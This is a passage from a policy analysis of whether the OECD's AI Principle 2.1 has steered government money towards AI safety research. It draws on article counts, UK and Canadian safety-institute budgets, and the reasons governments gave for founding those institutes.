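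The OECD originally planned for the Index to assess both the trustworthiness and the innovativeness of countries' AI policies and practices, based on all ten principles, and to be ready for the 2024 review. The published version appeared nearly two years after that review and concentrates on the OECD's five policy recommendations. The five principles that describe trustworthy AI have no area of their own. This may simply reflect the available data, since it is much easier to count AI publications than to judge whether a country's AI is accountable.

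The OECD could close this gap. The Index is modular, so the OECD can add indicators as it develops them, and it plans to extend coverage beyond its members, according to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a notice from Ukraine's national repository of academic texts. An obvious indicator to add would be the share of publicly funded AI projects that study safety. The OECD already has a method for searching project summaries, but it would need a list of safety terms and funding data more recent than 2019.

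## Whether Principle 2.1 has steered money towards safety research

The claim that Principle 2.1 has steered money towards safety research combines four premises:

1. Principle 2.1 calls for safety research.
2. Adherents spent more on AI research after May 2019, when ministers adopted the Recommendation.
3. An identifiable part of their spending went to safety research.
4. That part would have been smaller without the Recommendation.

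The first premise is only weakly true. Principle 2.1 covers safety research through its link to Principle 1.4, but a government can satisfy Principle 2.1 without funding any safety research. The second premise is helpful but not essential, because a government could move money to safety research within a flat budget. The fourth premise is the hardest to test, but it distinguishes whether Principle 2.1 caused a shift in funding or merely coincided with one.

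### Growth in AI research

The OECD's figures are of little help with the second premise. Its count of government-funded projects stops in 2019, and it estimates that EU spending on AI research rose more slowly than prices between 2019 and 2023.

More recent budgets suggest that spending on AI is rising. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has committed a record £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. This is its biggest single area of investment, at about £400 million a year. Canada's latest national AI strategy includes C$2.3 billion in spending, as Riehl reported in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (2026), though a national strategy funds much besides research.

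Research output has grown too. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of English-language academic articles on AI rose by 35% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 11% in France, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. Articles are an indirect sign of public funding, since companies pay for some of the research, but the second premise is probably true of most large adherents.

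### The share of AI research devoted to safety

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023, or some 45,000 articles. Newer data for 2019 to 2024, from ETO's *AI safety*, imply a share of about 3%, or roughly 56,000 of 1.84 million articles. The first total is based on the 11,829 safety articles with authors at American organisations, which are 21% of the world total, and the second on the 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors, which are 25% of all AI articles.

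The rise from 2% to 3% may not be real. In the older data, 30% of the safety articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The newer data contain fewer such articles, even though they drop 2018 and add 2024, when the field was much larger. ETO had meanwhile improved its records of authors' affiliations and its classification of research fields, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Such changes could easily move the share by a percentage point.

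To make the estimate, staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand, using a written definition of safety research. ETO then wrote simple rules for predicting the label from keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication. It kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles the rule marked as safety research really were. ETO then used the rules' results to train a classifier (a program that sorts texts), which it ran on every English-language AI article in its database.

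ETO's broad definition covers research to make AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. It includes alignment, robustness and monitoring, but also explainability and bias, and it excludes most policy research. ETO therefore roughly measures the technical part of research for trustworthy AI on the narrow reading. The share of published AI research that aims to prevent serious harm is probably below 3%. ETO also can't count safety work that companies don't publish.

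A field's share of articles is also not the same as its share of money. A team that tests an advanced model for dangerous abilities may need far more computing power than a theorist who works on the mathematics of alignment, even if each publishes one article.

### Public budgets for safety research

Budgets give more direct evidence for the third premise, and in Britain and Canada some of them are specifically for safety.

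| Programme | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million, on top of its existing funding | Announced October 2026 |
| Alignment Project, led by the UK institute | Over £27 million, partly private | First round, after a launch in July 2025 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 |
| Canada's independent safety research programme | C$2.4 million awarded, from a grant of C$27 million | 2025 |

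HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £120 million for research, developing technical standards and testing new AI systems. The Alignment Project gives outside researchers up to £1 million each for alignment research. The UK government says it began with over £15 million, and the UK AI Security Institute says the project's first round supported more than 60 projects.

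The British package contains a larger sum, £165 million, for biosecurity. Most of this will pay for using AI to detect biological threats and for developing medical countermeasures. These efforts resemble the Singapore agenda's work on societal resilience, which fits poorly under Principle 2.1.

*Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) describes the C$50 million as an initial budget. Through the institute, the government granted C$27 million to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, for an independent programme. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million of this to 12 projects in 2025. One is on safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots, another tested the reliability of 11 leading models, and a third is about AI systems that handle some dialects worse than others.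 The third is clearly research for trustworthy AI but is safety research only in a loose sense, so even budgets with "safety" in the title slightly overstate spending on safety research.

More Canadian funding may follow. In *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, McLauchlan (2026) reported a combined total of over C$200 million for the safety institute and Canada's three national AI institutes. Three of the four recipients are general AI institutes, so the total is a poor measure of safety funding.

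The third premise is therefore true of Britain and Canada, but the sums are small. The first round of the Alignment Project, including its private money, is worth less than 2% of what UK Research and Innovation has committed to AI, although the two cover different periods. Britain and Canada are also probably not typical. A ministerial briefing, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), lists the ten members of an international network of safety institutes, and only eight of them are adherent countries, out of 48 adherents.

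### Private money

The Alignment Project, a government fund that has drawn companies into paying for safety research, is close to a model case of what Principle 2.1 asks for. OpenAI added £5.6 million, equal to about a fifth of the first round, and Microsoft also pledged support, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It is hard to know how much of this money is new. If OpenAI would otherwise have spent the £5.6 million on its own safety team, the British government changed who did the research without increasing the total. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but this is a contribution in kind and does not go to safety research.

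The OECD's reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process, an initiative on generative AI that began in May 2023, might give a wider view. Participating companies describe how they support safety research, among other things, but do not have to state how much they spend. Comparable figures would be useful, but they would be weak evidence of Principle 2.1's influence, because a company that increased its safety budget might be responding to the Hiroshima Process's own code of conduct, to its customers or to the prospect of regulation.

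### Why governments created the safety institutes

One way to test the fourth premise is to look at the reasons governments gave at the time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) opens with the release of ChatGPT, which the minister calls "a Sputnik moment for humanity". It argues for a public institute because developers' own safety research has no common standard of quality, and because only governments can run tests that depend on sensitive national security knowledge. Neither the foreword nor the account of the institute's mission mentions the OECD. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute as Britain's contribution to the testing that governments and companies had agreed on at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

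The Canadian briefing attributes the government's decision to create its institute to the rapid advance of AI, and cites the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris as background. It does not mention the OECD either. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, the responsible minister first signalled interest in such a centre while at Bletchley. The federal budget of April 2024 included the funding for it.

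The timing fits this explanation much better than it fits the Recommendation. The British paper describes the new institute as the first state-backed organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI. If that is right, no adherent set one up in the four and a half years after May 2019. Enough governments then did so within about a year to form an international network. ETO also found an especially large jump in safety articles in 2023.

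Missing citations don't prove that the Recommendation had no effect, because officials rarely list every document that influenced them, and a government that has just hosted a summit has good reason to credit the summit. The Recommendation could have had an earlier, less visible effect by making trustworthiness a normal subject for AI policy before ChatGPT made it urgent. But if it affected funding, some budget decision should have gone differently because of it, and the two governments with the clearest safety budgets both give other reasons for those budgets.

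### Programmes older than the Recommendation

Several of the bodies that the OECD listed as examples of implementation in 2024 existed before there was anything to implement:

| Example under Principle 2.1 | Start |
|---|---|
| Inria, France's national institute for digital science | 1967 |
| German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | 1988 |
| Data.gov, the US open data portal | 2009 |
| Open Data Institute, Britain | 2012 |
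| Vector Institute, Canada | 2017 |
| France's €445 million AI research programme | 2018 |

The Recommendation cannot have caused any of these. The OECD may still have been right to include them, because a government can implement a recommendation by continuing to do what it already does. But readers should not take the list, or the count of about 290 policy initiatives, as a record of the Recommendation's effects.

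An institute founded before the Recommendation could still have received new money because of it, and one founded afterwards may have been set up for other reasons. Italy set up FAIR, a national network for AI research, in 2022, so the Recommendation could have played a part. However, the money came from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which gave Italy a strong reason to start large research programmes quickly.

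Existing national strategies may also have influenced Principle 2.1. Canada and France had both launched AI strategies with large research budgets before the OECD's expert group first met in September 2018, so the group could recommend to other governments what leading ones were already doing.

### What adherents told the OECD

The evidence that Principle 2.1 has had an influence comes mainly from governments' own accounts. In the questionnaire for the 2024 review, most adherents reported positive outcomes from signing up, and a few were neutral. They said the principles helped them identify priorities, "allocate resources efficiently" and steer new initiatives. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national AI strategies draw on the principles.

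This suggests a plausible route from the Recommendation to research budgets. A ministry writing its first AI strategy might use the Recommendation as a respected template and, because it has a heading on research investment, include a chapter on research. The finance ministry would then have to provide some money for it. Only a few countries had national AI strategies in 2017, but 41 of the 46 adherents had one by January 2024, and most of those strategies treat AI research as a priority. The template could matter a good deal to a small country without much expertise in AI.

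There is also firm evidence that the OECD has influenced how other institutions think about AI. The EU's AI Act uses the OECD's updated definition of an AI system, and ETO's definition of safety research uses an earlier version of it.

The evidence about money is much weaker. The answers to the OECD's questionnaire came from government delegates to its own working group on AI, who had some reason to say that its flagship standard was useful. The OECD summarised the answers with words such as "most" and "several", and because some parts of the questionnaire drew few responses, "most adherents" may mean most of a small group. The answers also concern all ten principles together, and the principles could help a ministry allocate its resources efficiently without increasing them. Some adherents named limited resources, including for investment, as an obstacle to implementation. One said that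 more work may be needed to assess how effective the principles are, particularly against the risks of the most advanced systems.

National strategies also respond to other international pressures. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, argues that global rankings lead governments to treat AI as a matter of economic competitiveness and competition for talent, rather than of ethics, for example. The paper examines the content of the rankings and the data they share, not budgets, so it doesn't establish how much the rankings affect spending. But if the argument is even partly right, a government could copy the OECD's heading on research investment into its strategy and then spend the money on whatever would improve its ranking, which would increase spending on AI research without improving safety.

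### Comparing adherents with other countries

If Principle 2.1 had moved research towards safety, safety's share of AI research should have grown faster in countries that adhere to it than elsewhere. ETO's article counts allow a crude test of this. China and India can serve as the comparison group because they had not adhered by December 2023.

| Country | Safety's share of AI articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in AI articles | Growth in safety articles | Safety's share in 2024 relative to 2019 |
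|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 35% | 66% | 1.2 times |
| Germany | 3.9% | 43% | 139% | 1.7 times |
| Canada | 3.4% | 43% | 137% | 1.7 times |
| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 48% | 119% | 1.5 times |
| France | 2.9% | 11% | 109% | 1.9 times |
| Italy | 2.5% | 70% | 176% | 1.6 times |
| Japan | 1.6% | 14% | 130% | 2.0 times |
| China (not an adherent) | 1.5% | 119% | 365% | 2.1 times |
| India (not an adherent) | 1.2% | 212% | 1,481% | 5.1 times |

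The last column divides the growth in safety articles by the growth in all AI articles. In Britain, for example, safety articles grew to 2.19 times their 2019 number and all AI articles to 1.48 times, so safety's share grew to about 1.5 times its 2019 level. Safety's share rose in all nine countries, but it rose most in the two that had not signed up to the Principles.

This is some evidence against a large effect, though not very strong. China and India started from a lower share, and a small share is easier to double. The counts also leave out articles published only in Chinese. More fundamentally, both countries belong to the G20, whose own AI principles include the opening of Principle 2.1. That text could have influenced funding in China and India too, in which case they are not a valid comparison group.

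A better study might check whether safety budgets changed in countries that joined late, such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia, after they joined. But only a few countries joined late, and governments do not join at random. A government is most likely to sign an AI standard when it has already decided that AI is important, and that decision would probably raise its research budget whether it signed or not.
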